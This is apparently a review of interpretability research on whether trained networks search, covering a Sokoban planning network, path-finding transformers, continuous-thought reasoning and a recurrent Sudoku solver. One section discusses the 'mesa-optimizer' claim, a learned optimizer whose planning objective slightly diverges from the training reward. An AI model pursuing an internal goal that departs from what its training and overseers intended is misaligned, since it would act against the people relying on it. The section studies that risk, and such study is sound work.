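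There is much less evidence that the network remembers the failure, and the researchers have not shown that it keeps a record of the branches it has tried. The erased squares might serve as one. A new route cannot easily extend into them while they remain negative, so they would act like the marks depth-first search leaves on visited cells. This record would last only as long as the activations do, and unlike a SAT solver's learned clause, it would not store a general reason for the failure.

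The DRC carries two kinds of grid from one tick to the next: the hidden state, which contains the path channels, and the cell state, which can hold older information. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by 21.3 percent. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The network therefore doesn't need a separate list of failed branches in the cell state to solve most levels, though losing such a list could explain part of the 21.3 percent drop.

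According to the researchers' informal notes on individual channels, one long-term channel in the second layer seems to hold alternative paths as well as the intended one, and removing it made some solutions slightly longer. The notes do not show whether these alternatives include branches that the network has already tried. If they do, the channel could help the network avoid repeating a mistake or cause it to repeat one.

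### Four components of search

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that parts of the network correspond to the four components they say a search algorithm needs. For two of these, the heuristic and the value function, they describe what several programs use, including A*, the chess program Stockfish, and AlphaZero and MuZero, which learn to play games with the help of a search tree. The last row of the table gives the closest counterparts in the Sokoban network.

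| System | What guides exploration | What decides the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A* | distance so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance | the actual length of the completed path |
| Stockfish | rules for ordering moves and skipping unpromising ones | a learned evaluation of the positions where exploration stops |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | a formula that combines learned move preferences with values found so far | value estimates carried back from explored positions |
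| Sokoban network | extension kernels and competition between directions | the strongest path activation |

In all of these programs, exploration changes how the program rates its options at the start. The best argument that the Sokoban network searches is that the same thing happens there. At D1, "down" initially has a much higher activation than "right", but the order reverses after the route reaches the wall. The network has explored the consequences of one option, at least in the sense of extending a route, and the result has changed its choice at an earlier point.

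A wave that only spreads marks across open squares never abandons a blocked path. Neither does an activation that fades whether or not the route ahead is blocked. The network's process therefore counts as search if search only requires considering candidates one after another, as depth-first search does.

If search requires a system to rate complete plans against each other, the backtrack level is weaker evidence of search. The network never finished the bad plan, and it selected the replacement because the first branch had failed, so it did not need to estimate how good either plan was. This requirement seems too narrow, since a person who tries keys in a lock until one fits is searching without ranking the keys. But the distinction matters for what the network might do elsewhere, because a network that drops blocked routes may not be able to choose the better of two routes that both work.

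The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which reduces the distance it walks. Separate routes for each box do not explain this behaviour, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch. The decision may involve a form of evaluation that does not appear in the path channels alone.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

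The researchers go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that is itself an optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues had already applied this label to their copy of the DRC in 2024, despite finding very little evidence of search. They released their copy as a model organism, a simple system that others can study in place of a more complicated one.

The later paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, based on the network's planning process and its value-like path activations. The word "agentic" distinguishes this network from transformers that fit a linear regression to examples in their input. Those transformers may optimize something internally, but they do not act in an environment.

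Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer. The network plausibly meets this definition, since gradient descent produced it and its planning favours connected routes from boxes to targets. Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to represent its objective explicitly. The closest thing to this that the researchers have found is the positive activation that targets contribute to routes.

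Taufeeque and colleagues consider it benign that this activation ignores the per-step penalty. The network's overall estimate of future reward probably reflects path length, but that estimate has no known role in choosing between routes. The researchers have therefore found a small mismatch between what training rewarded and what the planning process favours. They have not shown that the network will pursue a harmful or unexpected goal when the two conflict.

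Researchers could test whether the target activation acts as a goal by writing a false target into the channels that mark targets, at an empty square. If the network then planned a route to that square, avoided obstacles and replaced the route when a wall blocked it, the target activation would be directing the whole planning process. If only the activations at nearby squares changed, the target activation would be better described as one local input among many.

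The label "learned optimizer" also covers systems that do much less. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because the network's method can connect any two points in a maze. It adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. If dead-end filling is enough, a network can qualify without backtracking or comparing plans, so the label doesn't establish whether the Sokoban network searches.

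The paper's title has become more cautious about search. The paper appeared in June 2025 as *Interpreting learned search*. By 3 December 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had renamed it *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published it under that title in 2026. The new title refers to the parts the researchers found and leaves open whether they amount to search. The published abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm". However, the paper still makes the mesa-optimizer claim, and the researchers' slides treat search and optimization as the same thing.

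## Transformers that find paths without undoing anything

The Sokoban network sometimes chooses a branch too early and then drops it. Several small transformers seem to find paths through graphs without reversing a choice in this way. A graph is a set of points, called nodes or vertices, with edges connecting some of them. These transformers gather information about the graph layer by layer until they can output the next node on a path.

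They do this mainly by attention. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each token, and an attention head copies information from one token's position to another's. The head scores how well the positions match and copies mostly from the highest-scoring ones.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied how a transformer finds paths in binary trees, where every node except the root has exactly one parent and no node has more than two children. Each tree had 16 numbered nodes. The input listed the edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root. The goal was always a leaf (a node without children). The network had to write the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, using a single pass through its layers for each node.

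The network had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so the network could not have memorised them.

Each edge appears in the input as a parent token followed by a child token. The first layer's attention head copies the parent's identity to the child's position. A probe at that position identified the edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The same layer copies the goal to the last position, where the network makes its prediction.

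Later layers climb the tree using what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. If the last position holds node B, a deduction head finds the edge in which B is the child and copies B's parent to the last position. Suppose the path from the root to the goal is 1, 7, 4, 9:

| Layer | What the head copies | Chain at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal | 9 |
| 2 | the parent of 9 | 4, 9 |
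| 3 | the parent of 4 | 7, 4, 9 |
| 4 | the parent of 7 | 1, 7, 4, 9 |

The chain has reached the root, so the next step is 7. Five layers follow the first one, so the network can climb at most five edges this way.

To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if a hypothesis is correct. Here, the hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They chose pairs of trees that had the same node at that height and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. They then computed

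(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where the three losses measure the prediction errors of the altered network, a network that guesses evenly and the original network. A result of 1 means the replacement did no harm.

For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1. The trees in each pair could differ in every other respect, so this is good evidence that the heads pass on the node the hypothesis predicts and little else that matters. The researchers analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves upwards, but preliminary checks suggested that the network processes other orders similarly.

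### Paths longer than five edges

For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once. It uses positions whose tokens are no longer needed, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each one usually starts from the same node in every tree. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6. The registers come before the goal in the input, and each position can read only earlier ones, so these climbs start without any information about the goal.

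The last layers then merge chains that overlap. If the last position holds B–C–goal and a register holds A–E–B, copying the register's chain produces A–E–B–C–goal, which is two edges longer. The Sokoban network similarly joins route segments that it has built outward from boxes and targets.

A probe recovered the chains in the registers with an F1 score of 92.8 percent after the fourth layer. Replacing the registers' activations with those from another tree had no effect on predictions for paths of up to four edges and little effect at five, but it changed predictions substantially for longer paths.

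If the chains still don't connect, the network can make an informed guess. The heads in the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. They attend to every edge except those leading down from the current node, and each of these edges raises its parent's score and lowers its child's.

If every change is worth one point, a child of the current node scores 1 if it has one child and 0 if it is a leaf. Elsewhere in the tree, a node with one child scores 0 and a leaf scores −1. Guessing that the next step is not a leaf is sensible because a leaf can only be on the path if it is the goal, and the network would already have found a goal one step away by climbing. The guess works especially well on long paths, which leave few of the 16 nodes for side branches.

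### Why the tree leaves nothing to undo

This process never removes a node from a chain, and chains that never connect go unused. But climbing from the goal never requires removing a node. Each node has only one parent, so a deduction head has only one edge to follow, and every step it takes is correct. A network that started from the root would have to choose between two children at many nodes and could go down the wrong branch.

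The result therefore shows that a transformer can plan several steps ahead by extending a path without removing any of it, but it cannot show whether transformers backtrack. It is also weak evidence of search, because there is only one path to find. In its final guess, the model compares several child nodes, but only by whether each has children of its own.

Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the network's last few layers with a trained linear readout, which shows the best guess for the next node after each layer. As with the logit lens, a change in this guess need not be a revision. The guess could switch from one child to another because a chain has grown by one node and reached the current node.

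### Directed graphs with real choices

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs whose edges run in one direction and never form a loop. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. A vertex can have several edges leading in and several leading out, so the network faces choices whether it works forward from the start or backward from the goal. If each edge stands for a rule such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", finding a path from one statement to another means finding a proof.

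The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a network has to look ahead to identify the right branch:

lookahead = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest other branch).

If the goal is six steps away but every wrong branch ends within two, the lookahead is two, because ruling out the wrong branches is enough.

In random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and with 41 vertices it almost never exceeds six. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated training graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. For each graph, they built a chain from the start to the goal and gave the start other branches at least as long. They then added a chain leading into the start and more vertices with random edges, so that the network could not succeed by simple tricks such as counting edges.

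They trained networks with six layers and one attention head per layer on 883 million examples. The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on every kind of test graph. The one trained on ordinary random graphs often failed at larger lookaheads, including some it had occasionally seen in training. A third network, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12, could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no larger ones.

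### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues concluded that the successful networks use an algorithm they call exponential path-merging. Each vertex v stores a set R(v) of vertices that the network has found to be reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a vertex u at the edge of this set and merges the two sets:

new R(v) = R(v) ∪ R(u).

All vertices can do this at the same time, so the sets can roughly double their reach with each layer. In a chain of eight edges, 0 → 1 → 2 → … → 8, the set at vertex 0 grows as follows:

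| Layer | Vertex 0 copies from | Set that it copies | Set at vertex 0 afterwards | Reach in edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | {1} | {0, 1} | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | {1, 2} | {0, 1, 2} | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | {2, 3, 4} | {0, …, 4} | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | {4, …, 8} | {0, …, 8} | 8 |

The first layer only reads edges from the input, so the doubling starts at the second. By this count, six layers could cover up to 32 edges, while a breadth-first search that moved one edge per layer would cover six.

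If the corridors in the ten-cell maze described earlier lead only away from the start, R(L1) is {L1, L2, L3} after two layers and cannot grow further. After three layers, R(R1) is {R1, R2, R3, goal}. A network at the junction J can then choose R1 because R(R1) contains the goal. R(L1) is still present and still correct, so the network has nothing to undo.

Networks can also run the algorithm in reverse by storing, for each vertex, the vertices that lead to it. In the first two layers of one trained network, vertices on the path copied from the vertex one step earlier. They copied from two steps earlier in the third layer and four steps earlier in the fourth, the same doubling pattern as in the table. Another network seemed to mix the two directions.

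### Reconstructing the computation

To find the algorithm, the researchers reconstructed what the network did on individual inputs. They set each attention weight in the last layer, one at a time, to zero or to a large value, and marked it as important if the score of the network's answer dropped enough. They also marked a weight in an earlier layer as important if changing it affected the important weights in the last layer. They then altered vertex labels and positions in the input to see what information each important copying step depended on.

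Finally, they worked forwards from the input. They considered a step explained if the positions involved already held the information it needed, and kept only steps that led to the answer. They counted an example as path-merging if an unbroken sequence of merges carried all of the path's vertices to the final position.

The researchers analysed 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead. They report that path-merging explains almost all examples for the trained networks, and that the method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network. The merges were often smaller than they could have been. The networks had more layers than they needed, so training put little pressure on them to merge the largest available sets. This may be why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 did not generalise far.

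The evidence is stronger for the correct path than for the wrong branches. The test follows vertices between the start and the goal, and the reconstruction discards steps that do not contribute to the answer, so the results do not directly show that the network builds complete sets along every dead end. It probably does, because the vertices on the path cannot be identified in advance. Saparov and colleagues also note that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path-merging on some examples.

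### Larger graphs and written-out search

For each maximum graph size, the researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 different random starting weights, with 236 million examples per network. The share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. With graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks improved faster at first but did not reach the full solution any sooner.

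Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers larger would not give them robust search abilities, though they acknowledged that much larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny compared with modern language models and were trained only on graphs, so the result is weak evidence about language models. It does show that an algorithm can be hard for a network to learn even when the network has more than enough layers to run it.

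The researchers also tested whether writing out a depth-first search would help. The input contained the graph and the vertices visited so far, and the network had to name the next vertex to visit. Suppose edges lead from 8 to 4 and 3, from 4 to 1, and from 3 to 6, and the goal is 6. After the search visits 8, 4 and 1, it has reached a dead end, so it backtracks from 1 to 8 and the correct next vertex is 3, the unvisited child of 8.

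Three layers were enough to learn this task at every graph size tested, although larger graphs made it harder. Longer jumps back were initially a problem, but inserting random gaps into the written lists during training largely solved it.

In another version, the researchers split each step in two. The network first chose a visited vertex that still had an unvisited child, then named the child. It did well at choosing the vertex but poorly at naming the child on large graphs. Deciding where to resume was therefore not the main difficulty, even though it seems the most distinctive part of depth-first search.

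### Search or reachability?

Saparov and colleagues describe path-merging search. Like breadth-first search, it covers all branches without committing to one and selects a branch at the end because it contains the goal. It therefore appears to be search without revision inside a trained network.

The opposing view is that the network mostly computes reachability, and only the final choice of a vertex selects anything. In the forward version of the algorithm, the set R(v) depends only on the graph, not on the goal. Building these sets is propagation by the definition used here. Breadth-first search can stop when it reaches the goal, whereas path-merging uses the goal only after it has built the sets. In the maze, the final choice only checks whether "goal" is in R(L1) or R(R1).

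The sets are also not plans, because {R1, R2, R3, goal} does not give the order of the cells, and a set could include several routes and dead ends. The network therefore has no sequences of actions to compare, so it does not search if search requires comparing them. The network as a whole does search if considering possible next moves and choosing one by its consequences is enough, since it chooses R1 because of the goal four cells away from J.

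The second reading is reasonable, but it makes search a property of the whole computation, not of the layers that do most of it. Changing only the goal and comparing the sets in the middle layers could test how far the goal guides the process. If the sets stayed the same, the network would be building a general map before using it. If sets leading towards the goal grew faster, the goal would be guiding the exploration. Neither result would depend on whether the network ever removed anything.

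### Tripling the reach, and learning shortcuts

Later theory supports the idea that a transformer's reach can grow exponentially with its depth. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can identify which pairs of nodes are connected in any graph with two-way edges, as long as connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart.

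The proof uses a table A, in which the entry for nodes i and j is 1 if they share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying k copies of A gives A^k, which has a positive entry wherever j is within k steps of i. Attention multiplies three copies of what a layer stores, using two to calculate the scores and one as the content to copy. The first layer can therefore compute A · A · A = A³, and the second A³ · A³ · A³ = A⁹.

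A node can copy from any other node whose set overlaps its own. If both sets extend r steps, the nodes can be 2r steps apart, and the copied set extends another r, so the new set can reach 3r steps. In path-merging, each node copies from a node already in its own set, so the reach only doubles.

In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable only up to nine steps, and three-layer networks only up to 27. The proof that 3^L is the limit for L layers assumes that no weight is negative, a restriction the networks in the experiments did not have. Without negative weights, nothing can cancel a score or lower it below zero, so if an early layer wrongly connects two nodes, the mistake survives to the output. A strictly monotone network of this kind therefore has to avoid false connections from the start.

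Ye and colleagues also explain why the choice of training graphs matters. A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The network had enough layers for these chains, where connected nodes are at most nine steps apart, but it had learned to treat nodes with many edges as connected, which is usually right in random graphs.

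Their analysis shows that training on graphs the network cannot solve with the proper algorithm encourages this shortcut. When the researchers trained a network only on graphs it could solve with that algorithm, it learned to solve the two chains. The leaf heuristic in the tree network may have arisen similarly, since it helps on paths too long for the deduction heads.

### Choosing edges by distance

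Other transformers find paths without spreading information along them layer by layer. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of up to ten nodes. The edges ran both ways, and the graphs could contain loops. One transformer reached 99.42 percent accuracy on new graphs.

The first layer seems to place the edges on a kind of map. To describe it, the researchers used the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node. Two of these nodes are joined if the original edges share an endpoint. They then calculated the line graph's normalised Laplacian,

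I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix, A records which nodes are joined and D records how many neighbours each has. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge a set of coordinates, and edges with many short connections between them tend to lie close together. Distances between edges in one network's activations had a correlation of 0.92 with distances on this map.

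In the second layer, some attention heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. From this, Cohen and colleagues derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it measures the distance on the map from every edge at the current node to every edge at the target. It then takes the edge with the smallest distance and repeats from the next node. At J in the ten-cell maze, the edge to R1 would be closer to the goal's edge than the edge to L1 is.

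This is a greedy method. It compares possible next steps by a score, but it does not follow any of them further, keep a set of open branches or go back. By the broad definition it performs a very shallow search, and the map already contains most of the information that looking ahead would provide.

The evidence that the network uses this algorithm is less direct than the evidence for deduction heads. Written as an ordinary program, the algorithm found the shortest path in 99.32 percent of test cases. But the researchers used more eigenvectors when one was not enough for a graph, while the network has to apply the same weights to every graph.

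The researchers found better evidence by testing a prediction. The map needs about as many dimensions as the graph has edges, and a ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so a network with too few dimensions should fail. Networks with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, but one with 32 did not. The 32-dimension network could learn when the researchers limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges, but not 35. A small network might struggle with more edges for other reasons, so changing the positions of edges on the map and seeing whether the path changes would be a more direct test.

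### A whole frontier in one vector

A language model that reasons in writing has to choose one word at a time, so it can follow only one branch at once. Coconut (chain of continuous thought) trains a model to feed its last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Each such state, called a continuous thought, could in principle hold several branches.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can use these states for a parallel breadth-first search. The network has to say which of two candidate vertices is reachable from a start. If V_c is the set of vertices within c steps of the start and u_v is the vector for vertex v, the thought after c steps is

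t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c.

The first layer copies the two ends of each edge to a single position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts from a vertex it contains, and adds the vertex at the other end. A final stage removes weak, accidental contributions and makes the remaining weights equal. After enough steps, the network chooses the candidate with the greater weight in the thought.

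In the ten-cell maze, V_2 contains the start, H and J. The next step adds L1 and R1, so the thought holds both branches, and the goal enters at step 6. The weight on H is 1/√2, or about 0.71, after one step and 1/√10, or about 0.32, after six. H stays in the set, but its weight falls as cells are added because the vector's length is fixed. A readout with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the network had dropped H.

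The proof requires a number of thoughts equal to the length of the longest shortest path in the graph. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of vertices, but no one has proved that so many are necessary.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA, a set of artificial logic questions with two possible answers. With continuous thoughts it was almost perfect, while a two-layer network that wrote its steps in words solved about 75 percent and a 12-layer one 83 percent. The researchers then measured how much attention each continuous thought paid to different edges:

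| Edges starting from | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vertices not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| all vertices reached so far | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| the newest vertices (the frontier) | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| the newest vertices, on the path to the answer | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The values vary widely between examples, but the pattern is close to breadth-first search. Older vertices fade in the trained network, unlike in the proof. This fading is probably not plan revision, because the network never committed to those vertices as a route and has already added their neighbours.

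The extra attention to edges on the correct path may mean that the network evaluates branches before it reaches the goal. That would make it more like search than path-merging, whose sets don't depend on the goal. The extra attention might instead reflect training, which used correct paths as examples, but another network trained to name random frontier vertices showed a similar pattern in its thoughts.

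A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation of how a network can learn to hold several branches when each training example shows only one. It analyzes how strongly a thought attends to edges leading out of its vertices. If this attention is too weak, the network cannot follow edges at all, but if it is too strong, vertices with many incoming edges dominate and the network may discard the correct branch. The researchers proved that, in a simplified model, the attention strengthens during training and then stays within limits, so several branches keep similar weights.

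They also point out that a model that can follow only one branch at a time must either plan the whole route in advance or backtrack from mistakes. A model that uses continuous thoughts needs to do neither, because a continuous thought can store the alternatives, as breadth-first search does.

### When the frontier disappears

Later work found this kind of frontier in fewer models than the early results suggested. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared models trained from scratch with ordinary language models later trained to use continuous thoughts. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several branches at once.

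Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other language models with Coconut and then removed the continuous thoughts. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0 percent either way. The final answer was already the leading candidate at the first thought, so the models seem to have found it while reading the question and then carried it forward. High accuracy with continuous thoughts therefore doesn't show that a model uses them to search.

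In a two-layer model trained from scratch, removing the thoughts reduced accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent, so the model clearly depended on them. But 13.8 percent is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, so part of the drop may have come from the input being unfamiliar to the model.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, a method that requires no extra training and feeds a model a weighted mixture of possible next words instead of a single word. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, replacing a mixture with its most likely word barely changed the internal states (average cosine similarity 0.996). The mixtures usually gave almost all their weight to one word anyway. The researchers suggest that ordinary language training teaches models to settle on a single word, which works against keeping several branches open.

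*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training models to reason in internal states. On ProsQA, three of them performed almost as well without any internal steps as with them, while the fourth, CoLaR, fell to about chance without them. CoLaR trains each internal state to match a compressed section of a written solution, which seems to prevent the model from taking a shortcut. However, Cui and colleagues found that closer supervision also reduced the variety of possibilities the states could hold.

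More varied training examples may not solve this problem. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on several valid written solutions to the same question did not improve Coconut or a similar method, CODI.

Cui and colleagues found internal states that held several candidates for the next step, but some candidates faded before the models had explored them far enough. They call this implicit pruning and conclude that the models do not faithfully carry out breadth-first search. A model that prunes early may discard the right branch and then need a way to recover it.

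## A recurrent Sudoku solver: backtracking or jumps between stable states

Most of the path-finding transformers either had no wrong choices to undo or kept their alternatives open. Sudoku is more likely to require revision, because a digit that looks possible can turn out to be wrong many cells later. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small recurrent network on very hard puzzles and saw some digits in its intermediate grids change as it worked. They compared this to depth-first search with backtracking. Later studies of the same network suggest that it often stays near a wrong answer for a while and then jumps to the right one.

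### A full grid after every round

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and many rearranged copies of them. It keeps a high-level and a low-level state, each with 512 numbers per cell. In each round, the low-level state updates four times and the high-level state twice. Each update uses four transformer layers, so a round uses 24 layers and the maximum of 16 rounds uses 384.

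After each round, an output layer scores every digit at every cell. The highest-scoring digits form a complete grid, so researchers can read the network's current answer without training a probe. A separate output estimates whether the grid is correct, and the network uses this estimate to decide whether to stop.

Training compares the grid after each round with the solution and adjusts the weights to reduce that round's error alone. It doesn't reward a round for producing a state that helps a later one. This probably makes it harder for the network to learn to try a digit and remove it later, though it doesn't rule that out.

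The test puzzles come from the Sudoku-Extreme collection. A conventional solver, tdoku, backtracks 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 times on another recent collection. A different method might not need to backtrack at all. HRM solved 55 percent of the test puzzles, while an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same examples, solved none.

### What the intermediate grids show

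Wang and colleagues drew HRM's decoded answers at successive steps, shading the cells that had changed and marking rule violations in red. For Sudoku, they wrote that "the strategy resembles a depth-first search approach", in which the model appears to explore possible solutions and backtrack at dead ends. In mazes, it appeared to explore several paths at once, eliminate blocked or inefficient ones, and then sketch a route and refine it. They said a definitive account of the algorithm was beyond their paper's scope.

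The Sudoku pictures show HRM replacing digits, but they support the comparison with depth-first search less well. A backtracking solver like the one Bertram and colleagues used fills one cell at a time and undoes its latest digit when an empty cell has no valid digit left. HRM's grids have no empty cells and no order of assignment, so HRM has no latest digit to undo, and it can change many cells at once.

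The readout method also makes the pictures harder to interpret. To decode each step, the researchers ran an extra high-level update, so each picture shows the grid the network would output if it updated at that moment. Some of these grids may never occur in a normal run.

### Long plateaus and sudden solutions

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) tracked HRM's error on individual puzzles. The error fell quickly at first, then stayed almost flat for many rounds. On the puzzles that HRM solved, it then dropped to zero within one round or very few. The average error over all test puzzles, however, declined smoothly.

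They also plotted the path of the internal state on a plane showing its two main directions of variation, and found four kinds of trajectory:

- **Trivial success:** the network finds the solution in the first few rounds.
- **Non-trivial success:** the state lingers around one point, then leaps in a perpendicular direction and finds the solution immediately.
- **Trivial failure:** the state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
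- **Non-trivial failure:** the state settles, but the grid is wrong.

Ren and Liu attribute the second and fourth kinds to competing fixed points, which are states that another round would leave unchanged. A true fixed point decodes to the solution, and a false one decodes to a wrong grid.

They tested this on a puzzle of the second kind by starting the network from many different states. When it started closer to the true fixed point, it reached the solution in one or two rounds. When it started closer to the false one, it went there first and stayed for a varying number of rounds, sometimes all of them. A clear boundary separated the two regions of starting states.

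Depth-first search would eventually find the solution whichever digits it tried first. HRM's success within its 16 rounds depended on where it started, which suggests it was not working through the possibilities in a systematic order.

### A count of conflicts

To describe the false fixed points, Ren and Liu counted how badly a grid breaks the rules of Sudoku:

E = Σ max(count(d, u) − 1, 0), summed over all digits d and all units u.

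The units are the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and count(d, u) is the number of times digit d appears in unit u. A row with two 4s adds 1 to E, and a row with three adds 2. E is 0 only for a grid that obeys all the rules.

In their example, the false fixed point lay at a shallow local minimum of E on the plotted plane. On the straight line from there to the true fixed point, E rose slightly before falling to zero, so a process that only reduced E would get stuck there. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may implicitly minimise something like E, but say it would be premature to claim so.

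A small example shows how such a barrier can arise. Suppose a grid is correct except for four cells, where two rows meet two columns. The rows pass through the same boxes, but the columns lie in different boxes. The cells hold 4 7 in the upper row and 7 4 in the lower row, but the solution has 7 4 and 4 7. Changing one cell at a time gives:

| Change | Upper row | Lower row | E |
|---|---|---|---|
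| none | 4 7 | 7 4 | 0 |
| upper left to 7 | 7 7 | 7 4 | 3 |
| lower left to 4 | 7 7 | 4 4 | 2 |
| upper right to 4 | 7 4 | 4 4 | 3 |
| lower right to 7 | 7 4 | 4 7 | 0 |

The first grid is wrong even though E is 0. Because the puzzle has only one solution, at least one of the four cells must contain a clue, which the first grid has overwritten. HRM can make this mistake because its design doesn't force it to keep the clues. An objective that led reliably to the solution would have to count changed clues as well as conflicts.

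### Failures on puzzles with one blank

Ren and Liu also gave HRM almost finished puzzles, with one row or one cell blank. It settled on the correct answer for only about 75 percent of them. On some, it found the solution early and then replaced it with wrong digits. On a few, it was wrong in every round, even with a single blank.

Any solver that checked which digit was missing from a row would fill one blank correctly. But HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little training in preserving a nearly complete grid. When Ren and Liu added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the hidden digits revealed, its failures on nearly complete grids disappeared. Those failures show that HRM had not learned a general method of checking grids, but they are weaker evidence about how it solves the hard puzzles it trained on.

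They also show that revision can be harmful. A solver that replaces a correct digit in a finished grid has revised its answer, but not because it reached a dead end.

### Why Ren and Liu call it guessing

Ren and Liu argue that HRM guesses because most rounds on a hard puzzle make no visible progress and the network tends to settle at the first fixed point it reaches. If this is right, more varied attempts should help. To vary them, they relabeled the digits, for example by exchanging all 3s and 8s, which produces an equivalent puzzle that HRM processes differently. They also used ten saved copies of the network from different points in training. They then took a majority vote among the runs in which the network had stopped on its own.

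| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Simplified puzzles in training | 59.9% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Saved copies and relabelled digits | 85.4% |
| All three methods | 96.9% |

The gains show that the outcome depends heavily on details that should not matter, such as which symbol stands for which digit. But the attempts are far from independent. Ten independent runs, each with a 55 percent chance of solving any given puzzle, would together solve 99.97 percent of puzzles. Relabelling, which used as few as nine extra versions of each puzzle, reached only 73.2 percent. Many runs must fail on the same puzzles, or wrong answers must sometimes win the vote.

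Ren and Liu also argue that the number of attempts should matter less to a system that reasons deliberately. This is less convincing, because systematic solvers can benefit from restarts too. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a transformer eliminates candidate digits as part of an explicit search that detects conflicts. After a conflict, the search normally restarts from the original puzzle. The researchers also tried returning to an earlier decision, but with the more fully trained of two models, no form of backtracking was more accurate than restarting.

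Voting over many runs also resembles parallel sampling with a checker. HRM's estimate of whether its grid is correct acts as an imperfect checker by excluding runs that do not stop. The combined system therefore searches, whether or not each run does.

### Gradual refinement on average

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, concluded instead that HRM gradually refines a solution held mainly in its high-level state. They intervened on the two states and measured how the share of correct cells changed, counting the cells given in the puzzle. Without intervention, the share was 81.8 percent.

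| Intervention | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in every round | −19.3 points | −19.3 points |
| Set to zero in a single round | −6.8 (first) to −26.0 (last) | at most −1.0 in the rounds listed |
| Frozen from near the start | −9.1 points | negligible |

Erasing the high-level state early does less damage than erasing it late, because the network has time to rebuild it. Freezing the state stops further refinement, so later freezes do less damage. Most of the improvement has happened by about the halfway point.

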